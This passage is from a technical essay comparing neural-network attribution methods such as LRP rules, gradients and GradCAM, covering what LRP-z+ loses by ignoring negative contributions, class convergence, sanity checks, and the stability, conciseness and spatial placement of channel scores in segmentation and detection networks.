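| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | LRP, integrated gradients | Pythia-70M | Keep only top features or neurons | About equal on features; LRP slightly ahead on neurons |

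## What is lost when negative contributions are ignored?

LRP-z+ counts only the contributions that increase a neuron's sum. This helps filter out gradient noise but hides the channels that reduce an output. Its scores may also depend less on the class being explained as it moves down through the layers.

### Channels that lower the output

In the five-channel network, removing channel D alone raises the output by 4. LRP-epsilon correctly gives D a score of −4, but LRP-z+ gives it 0, the same score it gives E, which the network doesn't use. LRP-z+ scores therefore can't distinguish a channel that suppresses the output from one that has no effect.

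LRP-z+ can even make a suppressing channel look like a supporting one if the channel feeds more than one neuron. Suppose channel G adds 1 to a neuron that receives 3 from other channels, and subtracts 5 from a second neuron that receives 8. The neurons output 4 and 3, which sum to a logit of 7. LRP-z+ gives G a quarter of the first neuron's relevance, or 1, and nothing from the second. But removing G changes the outputs to 3 and 8, which raises the logit from 7 to 11. LRP-epsilon counts both contributions and gives G a score of 1 − 5 = −4.

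Flipping tests barely penalise a method for ignoring negative contributions. In the five-channel network, LRP-z+ ranks D and E last, and by the time the test removes D, the ReLU it feeds is already off. Insertion tests are a little more sensitive: the LRP-z+ ranking has an area of 12.0 if E returns before D and 11.2 if D returns first, but its scores do not determine which order to use. The omission matters more to someone who wants to know why a detector gave a low score to an object it should have found, because a channel like D may have lowered that score.

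### How the class can fade from the scores

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argue in *When Explanations Lie* that ignoring negative contributions has a more general consequence. The image determines the activations, which determine the share of its relevance that each neuron passes to each of its inputs. Choosing a different class changes only the starting relevance at the output. Under LRP-z+, no share is negative, and each neuron's shares add up to 1.

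Suppose two neurons in a layer both draw on channels P and Q. The first passes 70% of its relevance to P and 30% to Q, and the second passes 40% to P and 60% to Q. We start with all the relevance on the first neuron to explain class X, and on the second to explain class Y. If the layers below divide relevance in the same proportions, the share that reaches the P side is as follows.

| Layers passed | Class X | Class Y | Difference |
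|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| 2 | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% | 2.7 |

Each layer reduces the difference between the two classes to 30% of what it was. After ten layers it is less than a thousandth of a percentage point, and both classes give P about 57.1%. The difference shrinks because each result is a weighted average of 70% and 40%.

In matrix form, each layer multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix of non-negative shares. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every list into a multiple of the same fixed list, so the starting relevance can change the overall size or sign of the scores but not their proportions. The theorem requires the matrices themselves to converge to a limit in which every neuron passes something on and every two neurons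 share at least one input.

The proof doesn't work for LRP-epsilon because its shares can be negative. The first neuron in the five-channel network passes on 78%, 67% and −44% of its relevance to A, B and D. Combining shares like these doesn't produce an average, so the classes don't have to move together.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with matrices of the same sizes as those in VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the product of random non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, within rounding error, after seven multiplications. In trained networks, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers for each of 200 pictures and propagated it down. They then compared the results of different random starts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Every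 modified backward rule they tested reached at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, one unusual LRP setting. With LRP-z+, the median was within a millionth of 1 even in a six-layer network.

DeepLIFT helps test what causes the convergence. It explains the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a reference image, and it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as it passes relevance back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

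They also compared LRP-z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture, using an intact VGG-16. The two maps were almost identical.

### Which rules and layers it affects

The theorem covers LRP-z+ and methods built on the same rule, such as Excitation Backpropagation, but not the plain gradient, GradCAM or LRP-epsilon. It also doesn't cover LRP-gamma, because that rule assigns negative shares. Sixt and colleagues didn't test LRP-gamma, but negative shares alone don't prevent convergence. The rule that doubles positive contributions (α = 2, β = −1) gives D a share of −100% in the five-channel network, and rules of this kind still converged in their experiments. At α = 5, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50.

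Pixel maps are affected most, because relevance has to pass through every layer to reach them. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet is affected least, because only one weighted sum separates it from the logit. In VGG-16, three fully connected layers separate the last convolutional layer from the logit, and convergence is fastest in fully connected layers because their neurons share all their inputs. Using LRP-epsilon in those layers postpones the problem until the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues tried this approach on VGG-16, the weights in the top layers could make regions of the map stronger or weaker, but couldn't change the finer pattern within them. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the approach did not prevent convergence across the whole map.

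Because convolutions mix neighbouring positions slowly, LRP-z+ may give every class the same proportions among the channels at one position but still give different positions different amounts of relevance. If the horse's position receives more relevance than the rider's, the channel totals will still favour channels that are active on the horse. The loss should therefore be smaller for segmentation and detection networks than for classifiers, because their relevance starts from particular pixels or a particular box.

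Dreyer and colleagues' prototype experiment suggests that some class information is lost. Channel scores predicted an image's class less reliably when LRP-z+ replaced LRP-epsilon in the convolutional layers, but still much better than chance, so the scores had not converged completely. The flipping results from the same study are harder to reconcile with the argument, because the recipe with LRP-z+ gave the better ranking on VGG-16.

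### Randomising the network

Sixt and colleagues followed up an influential test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The idea was that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the heatmaps at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the heatmaps with those of normally trained networks.

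The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed. Gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LRP, but the result for gradient times input should also apply to LRP-epsilon. They also showed that some heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network, so a plausible-looking map is weak evidence of a good explanation.

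Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in that study's code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical for early layers. They still confirmed the failure in their own version of the test, and found that LRP-z+ failed too, with maps that hardly changed even after they randomised convolutional layers.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's developers, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that these randomisation tests and removal tests favour different methods. On three classifiers, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred copies. In this removal test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation and LRP do badly in randomisation tests.

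One reason is the way researchers compare the maps. They often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *c*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *c*)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps A and B in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *c* is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the whole factor. A method that ignored the network and produced new random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. The noise in deep networks' gradients therefore helps the plain gradient pass.

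Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because much of the network's behaviour stays intact. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't make it relevant. In a ResNet, a shortcut can carry most of the signal past a randomised layer. Strongly active channels also tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Suppose one group of channels is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. When the more active group's contribution to a neuron is positive, their formula gives at most about a 3% chance that the less active group contributes more.

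This last point affects the six channel scores unequally. Five of them include the channel's activation, which doesn't change when the layers above are randomised, so those scores should keep some of their original order. The plain gradient doesn't include the activation, which gives it an advantage in this test.

The outcome can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), however, found the same general division as Sixt and colleagues, in that every method that left the gradient unmodified responded to randomisation.

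Binder and colleagues accept randomisation as a test of whether a map depends on the weights at all, but reject it as a way to rank methods that pass. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the convergence argument. Sixt and colleagues proved their theorem without randomising any weights, and the cat and spaniel maps came from an intact network. The objection about noise does apply to low values of their cosine measure, which show that a method hasn't converged but which random scores would also produce.

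*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues instead that maps from modified backward passes show which information in the picture the network used, not how much each input counted. If so, similar maps for a cat and a spaniel would be less surprising, since a network may use much of the same information to judge both. But this would also be a reason not to rank channels by LRP-z+, because a ranking needs scores of how much each channel counted.

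### Questions with known answers

We can test heatmaps without damaging the picture or the network by using a task where we know which part of the picture matters. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain surface, and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The network correctly answered 98.2% of the 39,761 questions about a single object, so a good heatmap for these questions should highlight that object.

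The benchmark measures this in two ways. Mass accuracy is the fraction of the total relevance that falls on the object. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. If the object covers 500 pixels and 400 of the 500 highest-scoring pixels fall on it, the rank accuracy is 0.8.

The best version of LRP used LRP-z+ in every hidden layer. Adding LRP-epsilon in the last three layers made the results slightly worse or made no difference, while LRP-epsilon in every layer "performed very poorly". GradCAM was among the two worst methods, and gradient times input did slightly worse than the plain gradient. LRP beat integrated gradients by at least 0.11 in mass accuracy and 0.08 in rank accuracy in the tests where the relevant objects were most narrowly defined. Merging BatchNorm into neighbouring layers didn't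 improve the LRP results.

These results favour LRP-z+ for finding the right place in a picture, but they can't show what it loses by ignoring negative contributions, because the researchers converted each map to positive values before scoring it. A pixel that counted against the answer was either dropped or treated like one that supported it. The researchers also chose the best variant of each method using the benchmark itself. One of the three, Samek, helped develop LRP.

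The success of LRP-z+ in this network is compatible with the convergence argument, which implies that its maps ignore the later layers. Here, the question changes the activations, and so changes the shares by which LRP-z+ divides relevance. In an ordinary classifier, the activations are the same whichever class we explain. LRP-z+ can therefore distinguish two questions about the same picture even if it can't distinguish "cat" from "spaniel".

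### Small changes instead of removal

A very different order comes from Valle, Pimentel and Veloso (2020), in *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations*. Their test changes all the pixels slightly and measures how large the change must be before the network gives a different answer. Each pixel moves in the direction that increases the network's error, by an amount proportional to its relevance. The smallest multiplier that changes the answer is ε⁻. They then repeat the test with the relevance inverted, so that the least relevant pixels move most, and call the new multiplier ε⁺. The score is the average gap:

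score = mean of (ε⁺ − ε⁻)

If the map is good, changing the relevant pixels should alter the answer much sooner than changing the irrelevant ones, so a higher score is better. These multipliers are unrelated to the ε in LRP-epsilon. The table gives median gaps for 5,000 pictures that VGG-16 classified correctly, first for the raw maps and then for maps multiplied by the picture, a common way to make them clearer.

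| Method | Raw map | Multiplied by the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 137 | 81 |
| Guided backpropagation | 63 | 43 |
| LRP-epsilon | 59 | 41 |
| GradCAM | 41 | 20 |

The gradient has a built-in advantage, because this test measures local sensitivity. Suppose the network's error has a gradient of 4 at one pixel and 1 at another. If a map divides its relevance in proportion to the gradient, 0.8 to 0.2, changing the pixels in that ratio increases the error by 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 for each unit of change. If the map divides its relevance equally, the error increases by only 2.5, even if the second pixel contributed more to the original answer.

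The gap between 81 and 41 also doesn't measure the gradient's lead over LRP-epsilon in its usual form. Valle and colleagues set ε to 1 and then multiplied the LRP map by the picture, although LRP already includes the input. With ε near zero, LRP-epsilon would nearly match the gradient map multiplied by the picture.

The pixel-level comparisons therefore don't agree on an order, and they differ from the channel results, so a method's record on heatmaps is a poor guide to how well it ranks channels. LRP-epsilon often came first in the channel tests, but gradient times input, its near equivalent, was among the weaker methods in both Binder and colleagues' and Blücher and colleagues' removal tests on pixels. There are two likely reasons. Noise builds up over more layers on the way to the pixels, and zero is just another colour for a pixel, while for a channel it means that the pattern is absent.

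### Subtracting the other classes

Before Sixt and colleagues, other researchers had noticed that LRP maps for different classes look alike. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, repeat the criticism that LRP is not class-discriminative. They use LRP-z+ in every layer except the input layer, so this criticism shouldn't apply to LRP-epsilon, whose scores change with the gradient of the chosen class.

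Two variants, CLRP and SGLRP, are meant to fix the problem by changing only the relevance at the output layer. As Sixt and colleagues describe it, CLRP (contrastive LRP) computes one map starting from the chosen class and another starting from all the remaining classes. It divides each map by its total, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative results to zero.

In the earlier example, P and Q received 61% and 39% of the relevance for class X after two layers, and 52% and 48% of the relevance for class Y. If these are the only classes, the contrastive scores for X are 9% for P and 0 for Q. The subtraction isolates what distinguishes the classes, but it removes Q from the explanation even though Q received 39% of the relevance for X. Qiu and colleagues object to this effect, reporting that both variants often remove important parts of the target object, and sometimes all of it,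 because those parts also support other classes.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction doesn't stop the convergence. After three layers, the contrastive score for P is only 2.7% and keeps shrinking with depth. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation has a similar limitation. It subtracts the effect of negative weights in the final layer, which makes the maps more specific to the class, but the layers below still use non-negative shares. Sixt and colleagues expect that adding more fully connected layers would make its maps insensitive to the class again.

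Qiu and colleagues propose starting LRP at the last convolutional layer instead. They multiply that layer's activations by GradCAM's channel weights, which can be negative, and then use LRP-z+ to pass these scores to earlier layers. To test the method on VGG-16, they kept the highest-scoring half of each picture's pixels, blurred the rest and measured the average percentage drop in the class probability. A small drop means that the map gave high scores to the pixels the network needed.

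| Layer | GradCAM applied directly | GradCAM scores passed down by LRP-z+ |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth pooling layer | 44.5 | 18.7 |
| Third pooling layer | 72.9 | 19.6 |
| Second pooling layer | 83.8 | 19.7 |

GradCAM's maps became much worse in earlier layers, while the combined method's maps barely changed. LRP-z+ can evidently pass class-specific scores down through several convolutional layers without losing their location. But these maps show only positions, and the convergence argument allows positions to keep different amounts of relevance while the proportions among channels become fixed. The flipping test would show whether the channel rankings are also preserved, and would require changing only the relevance at the last convolutional layer.

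## Which scores are steady, concise and well placed in the image?

A removal test measures whether the top-ranked channels mattered, but not whether a person can make sense of the ranking. Even an accurate explanation is hard to use if its scores change erratically from picture to picture or spread over hundreds of channels. Dreyer and colleagues also measured how much each method's scores vary and how many channels they spread over, and tested which maps best show where in the picture a channel's contribution comes from. They consider LRP-gamma a good compromise between faithfulness and simplicity in most of their experiments. Their results support this clearly on two of the four networks.

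### Variation and spread

For both measures, Dreyer and colleagues first convert each prediction's scores into shares by dividing every channel's score by the sum of the absolute scores in its layer. In the five-channel network, the absolute values of the LRP-epsilon scores (7, 6, 5, −4 and 0) add up to 22, so the shares are 31.8%, 27.3%, 22.7%, −18.2% and 0%.

The first measure, explanation variation, is the standard deviation of a channel's share over all predictions of the same class, averaged over channels and then over classes. If *s*ₖᵢ is the share of channel *k* in prediction *i*, *s̄*ₖ its average over the *n* predictions and *K* the number of channels, the variation for one class is

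σ = (1/*K*) Σₖ √( Σᵢ (*s*ₖᵢ − *s̄*ₖ)² / (*n* − 1) )

The second measure ranks the channels by the size of their shares, ignoring sign, and counts how many it takes to reach 80% of the total. In the example, A, B and C reach 81.8%, so the count is three of the five channels, or 60%.

These are the 2023 results for variation, in percentage points, with the lowest in bold:

| Method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
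|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| LRP-gamma | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| LRP-z+ | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Plain gradient | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Activation | **0.28** | **0.09** | **0.15** | **0.23** |

And for the percentage of channels needed to reach 80% of the attribution:

| Method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
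|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 26.5 | 37.8 | 34.9 | 23.1 |
| LRP-gamma | **22.2** | 34.0 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| LRP-z+ | 26.9 | 42.8 | 52.4 | 22.4 |
| GradCAM | 27.1 | **28.3** | **25.0** | **13.8** |
| Plain gradient | 33.2 | 42.7 | 36.7 | 28.4 |
| Activation | 61.4 | 63.2 | 68.3 | 45.9 |

Activation is the steadiest score on every network and also the most spread out.

### Why steadiness can mislead

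A method that gave every channel the same share in every picture would have zero variation but explain nothing. Activation partly shares this defect because it ignores which output we are explaining. Dreyer and colleagues attribute its low variation to channels being active whenever their pattern is in the picture, even when the network doesn't use that pattern.

The result also depends on how one pools the activations. In the 2022 preprint, maximum activation had a variation of 0.28 on the UNet, but mean activation had a variation of 0.77, higher than LRP-gamma (0.66) or LRP-z+ (0.47).

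The variation also depends on the number of channels. Suppose every share fluctuates by a tenth of its size. In a layer of 64 channels, the average share is 1.56%, so it varies by about 0.16 percentage points. With 512 channels, it varies by only 0.02 points. We therefore can't compare the variation of different networks, and an average over layers gives the most weight to layers with few channels.

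A more basic problem is that a network may recognise the same class in several ways. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) applied LRP to a version of YOLOv6 that finds cars in drone pictures of a flood. Grouping the training examples by their channel scores produced separate groups of white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry vehicles. In the first three groups, the detections relied on channels for vehicle parts of the matching colour. A faithful score has to differ between a white car and a red ambulance, but the variation measure counts this difference as noise.

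Such differences can also help reveal problems. The blurry group made up 11% of the examples, and its average scores pointed in almost the opposite direction to those of the whole class (a cosine similarity of −0.98), which Heydari and colleagues take as a sign of poor data. In another case, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. An unusually high score for a channel for the side windows of white vehicles helped expose the mistake.

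Heydari and colleagues tested the scores themselves only by flipping and insertion on this detector and on a network that outlines flooded areas. LRP-epsilon, the gradient and GradCAM did best, and activation did only slightly better than a random order. They still recommend rules such as LRP-z+ for image networks in general, because of earlier tests of where relevance falls in the image. They did not measure how steady or concise the scores were.

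### How few channels are few enough?

GradCAM needs the fewest channels on three of the four networks. It is more concise than the plain gradient on all four, probably because multiplying by the average activation gives low scores to channels that are sensitive but hardly active. On YOLOv6, GradCAM needs half as many channels as the gradient.

In a layer of 512 channels, however, GradCAM's 13.8% is still about 71 channels, and activation's 45.9% is about 235. Nobody is likely to examine 71 sets of example pictures to understand one detection. The measure shows how widely a method spreads its scores, but gives little information about the few channels a person would look at.

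Conciseness, like steadiness, isn't evidence that a score is right. A method that gave its entire score to one randomly chosen channel would be as concise as possible. On both detectors, GradCAM is the most concise method, but all three LRP rules beat it in the removal tests.

It also doesn't follow that 80% of the attribution is 80% of the output. In the five-channel network, the absolute values of the LRP-epsilon scores sum to 22, but the output is 14 because D's score offsets part of the others. In a deep network with many cancelling contributions, scores that offset one another may make up much of the absolute total.

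### Is LRP-gamma a good compromise?

We can test this view by calculating what changes when we replace LRP-epsilon, the most faithful method overall, with LRP-gamma:

| Network | Flipping score | Variation | Channels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | −1% | −14% | −16% |
| DeepLabV3+ | −14% | −57% | −10% |
| YOLOv5 | −15% | −34% | +17% |
| YOLOv6 | −6% | −39% | −22% |

The case for LRP-gamma is strongest on the UNet and YOLOv6, where it loses little faithfulness and is steadier and more concise. On YOLOv6, it is also the best method at insertion. GradCAM is more faithful and more concise than LRP-gamma on DeepLabV3+, and so is LRP-epsilon on YOLOv5. On those two networks, the only argument for LRP-gamma is its lower variation, and that argument depends on the extra variation in the other methods being noise.

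This assumption is more plausible for comparisons among LRP rules than for comparisons between LRP and activation, because all the LRP rules take the output into account. *HiLRP* (2026), a paper on explaining vision transformers, reports that raising γ reduces noise but also biases explanations towards positive contributions. It uses a γ of 0.25 in most places, but needs a lower value for the deep stacks of convolutions in networks that combine convolutions with attention. The best γ may therefore differ between networks, and Dreyer and colleagues report results for only one version of the rule.

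Using LRP-epsilon only for the upper layers may not prevent noise. In the preprint, Dreyer and colleagues found that LRP-epsilon and the gradient were noisy mainly in the lower layers but could also be noisy higher up, as in layer 20 of the UNet.

### Small changes to the same picture

A better way to isolate noise is to change a picture so slightly that the features the network uses can hardly have changed, and compare the scores before and after. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, did this for pixel maps of VGG-16. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the map from LRP-epsilon with ε = 0 by 1.5%. The maps from the other rules they tested, including LRP-z+, changed by only 0.06 to 0.11%.

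This happens because gradients jump when a ReLU switches on or off. The earlier neuron, with contributions of 100 and −99.9, switches off if the second contribution changes to −100.1. Its output falls by only 0.1, but the first channel's LRP-epsilon score falls from 100 to 0. Under LRP-gamma with γ = 0.25, the score falls from 0.5 to 0, and under LRP-z+ from 0.1 to 0. Max-pooling can make scores jump under any of the rules, because a small change can alter which position has the largest value.

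The problem looks worse in pixel maps than in channel scores, because the relevance has to pass through every layer. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) measured stability at a single feature layer in three segmentation networks. They altered each picture slightly with noise, blur, a flip or a change in brightness or contrast, and correlated the heatmaps from before and after. They compared gradient times activation at each position with three other methods: a form of GradCAM, a method that masks regions of the picture, and a combination of masking and gradient times activation.

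Gradient times activation was the steadiest, with an average correlation of 0.978. Masking regions was the least steady but the best at finding pixels whose removal lowered the network's confidence. The benchmark includes no LRP rules, but LRP-epsilon computes gradient times activation in a ReLU network.

LRP-epsilon has some of the highest variation in Dreyer and colleagues' results, but its equivalent is the steadiest method in Sakib and colleagues' results. Among other differences between the experiments, Sakib and colleagues' heatmaps combine all the channels, so noise in individual channels could cancel, and they compare two versions of one picture instead of different pictures of a class. If the choice of pictures is the main reason the results differ, much of the variation that Dreyer and colleagues measured reflects real differences between pictures. Repeating the small alterations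 with channel scores from all six methods would settle this.

### Averaging over altered copies

One remedy for noise is to explain many slightly altered copies of a picture and average the results. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, asked how quickly such averages settle. If a score always lies within an interval of width *r*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over *m* independent copies is within

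*r* · √( ln(2/δ) / (2*m*) )

of its long-run value. Every method therefore improves at the same rate, with four times as many copies halving the error. But a method whose scores cover ten times the range needs a hundred times as many copies for the same guarantee.

For the gradient, Binder and colleagues' bound on *r* grows with the product of the sizes of the weights in all the layers. For LRP-z+, *r* is at most 1 if the starting relevance is 1, because each neuron only divides up what it receives. Their bound for LRP-gamma in a network of *n* layers, when γ is at least 4, is

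*r* ≤ (2*b*)ⁿ⁻¹ · (*b* + 1/(√γ − 1)), where *b* = (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − √γ)

With γ = 100 and ten layers, this comes to about 1,600, so the guarantee is far weaker than for LRP-z+. The proof also requires each neuron's negative contributions to total less than √γ times its positive ones, and γ to be greater than 1, which excludes the usual value of 0.25.

Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and made two sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies of each, either by adding noise or by changing the colours. They measured the distance between the two sets' average maps. Before scaling, this distance was often hundreds or thousands of times larger for the gradient than for LRP, partly because the two methods produce numbers of different sizes. The table gives the results after scaling every average map to the same length. A value of 3 means the typical distance was three times as large for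 the squared gradient as for LRP, so values above 1 favour LRP.

| Network | LRP-z+ | LRP-gamma (γ = 100 or 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 2.8 to 4.9 | 2.8 to 4.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.1 to 3.1 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 3.3 to 5.1 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

LRP-z+ was steadier than the gradient on all three networks. LRP-gamma was steadier on the two convolutional networks but much less steady on Swin, a transformer. This may be because Binder and colleagues used the simple form of LRP-gamma, whose denominator can come close to zero when a neuron's sum is negative.

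Even on ResNet-50, LRP-gamma was not reliably better than the gradient. With γ = 100 and 100 copies, its typical distance was half the gradient's, but a picture-by-picture test found no significant advantage. Binder and colleagues observe that γ = 100 is often too small, because a few pictures then produce very large distances. That is a reason for caution about the much smaller γ of 0.25, though channel scores may be less affected than pixel maps because they sum over positions.

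### Where a channel's contribution comes from

A channel's score doesn't show which part of the picture it comes from. To find channels that a network uses for the background, Dreyer and colleagues calculate a context score. For each picture, they divide the channel's positive attribution outside the object's true outline or bounding box by the channel's total positive attribution, then average over pictures. If a channel has a positive attribution of 8 on the horse and 2 on the hurdle, its context score for that picture is 0.2.

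The score depends on both the class and the map. One channel in YOLOv6 responds to wavy textures, which are inside the object when they are blankets on a bed or a bird's feathers, but outside it when they are the water around a boat. If a picture contains several giraffes and we ask about one of them, a channel for spotted skin is active on all of them, so its activation map puts most of the attribution outside the chosen giraffe.

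Dreyer and colleagues' solution is to compute a separate heatmap for each channel. They run LRP down to the channel's layer, set the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero, and continue down to the pixels. The resulting heatmap is much finer than a deep layer's grid.

To check the context scores, they replaced the background with noise, grey or random colours, either completely or at half strength, and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. If the relevance is *R* before and *R*′ after, the change is

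|*R* − *R*′| / max(|*R*|, |*R*′|)

A fall from 10 to 4 counts as 0.6. They averaged these changes over all pictures, giving more weight to pictures where the channel had more relevance, and called the result background sensitivity. A channel with a high context score should also have a high background sensitivity. The table gives the correlation between the two scores and the typical error (the root mean square difference), both in per cent.

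| Map | Correlation | Error: UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP heatmap for one channel | 69.4 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| LRP relevance in the layer | 66.8 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| Activation | 65.1 | 47.6 | 35.5 | 37.7 | 41.4 |
| Guided GradCAM | 43.0 | 27.2 | 19.3 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| Spatially sensitive GradCAM | 40.1 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 28.9 | 23.9 |
| GradCAM | 24.7 | 27.8 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 23.1 |

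Activation ranks the channels fairly well but overestimates how much they depend on the background, so its correlation is good and its error is large. For example, if the true values were 10, 20 and 30 and a method estimated 50, 60 and 70, the correlation would be perfect but every estimate would be 40 too high.

GradCAM's low correlation is harder to explain. A positive GradCAM weight cancels out of a channel's context score, which makes the score the same as for activation. The two scores can differ only in pictures where the weight is negative and the channel has no positive attribution (or where activations can be negative). If Dreyer and colleagues counted those pictures as zero, GradCAM's context score would partly measure how often the average gradient was negative, which may be unrelated to the background.

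The separate heatmaps are only slightly better than the relevance already available in the layer. In the preprint, which gives the correlations by network, most of the improvement came from YOLOv5 (0.80 against 0.71). On the other three networks, the difference was 0.01 or 0.02.

The comparison may also favour LRP, because background sensitivity is measured as a change in LRP relevance. Dreyer and colleagues also used LRP-z+ to choose the 50 channels per class and the 15 pictures per channel for the context scores. A channel's relevance can change for reasons unrelated to where the channel is active. In the five-channel network, suppose that A responds to the object and D to the background. Erasing the background sets D to zero, which raises A's LRP-z+ score from 4.85 to 7. This gives A a sensitivity of 31%, although A is active only on the object. Under LRP-epsilon, A's score stays at 7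 and its sensitivity is zero.

A more neutral test would zero each channel, with and without the original background, and compare how much the logit drops. Dreyer and colleagues' frisbee experiment came close to this but covered only a few channels.

Researchers also disagree about what a well-placed attribution is. Sakib and colleagues penalize a method if removing its highest-scoring pixels outside the object changes the network's confidence in the object. On Pascal VOC, they measured this effect for gradient times activation at about 2.57 on DeepLabV3, compared with 0.27 and 0.12 on the other two networks. But if a network uses a dog to find a frisbee, a faithful explanation has to assign some relevance to the dog. Dreyer and colleagues' context score is designed to reveal this dependence, so what Sakib and colleagues treat as an error in the explanation may be a correct finding about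 the network.
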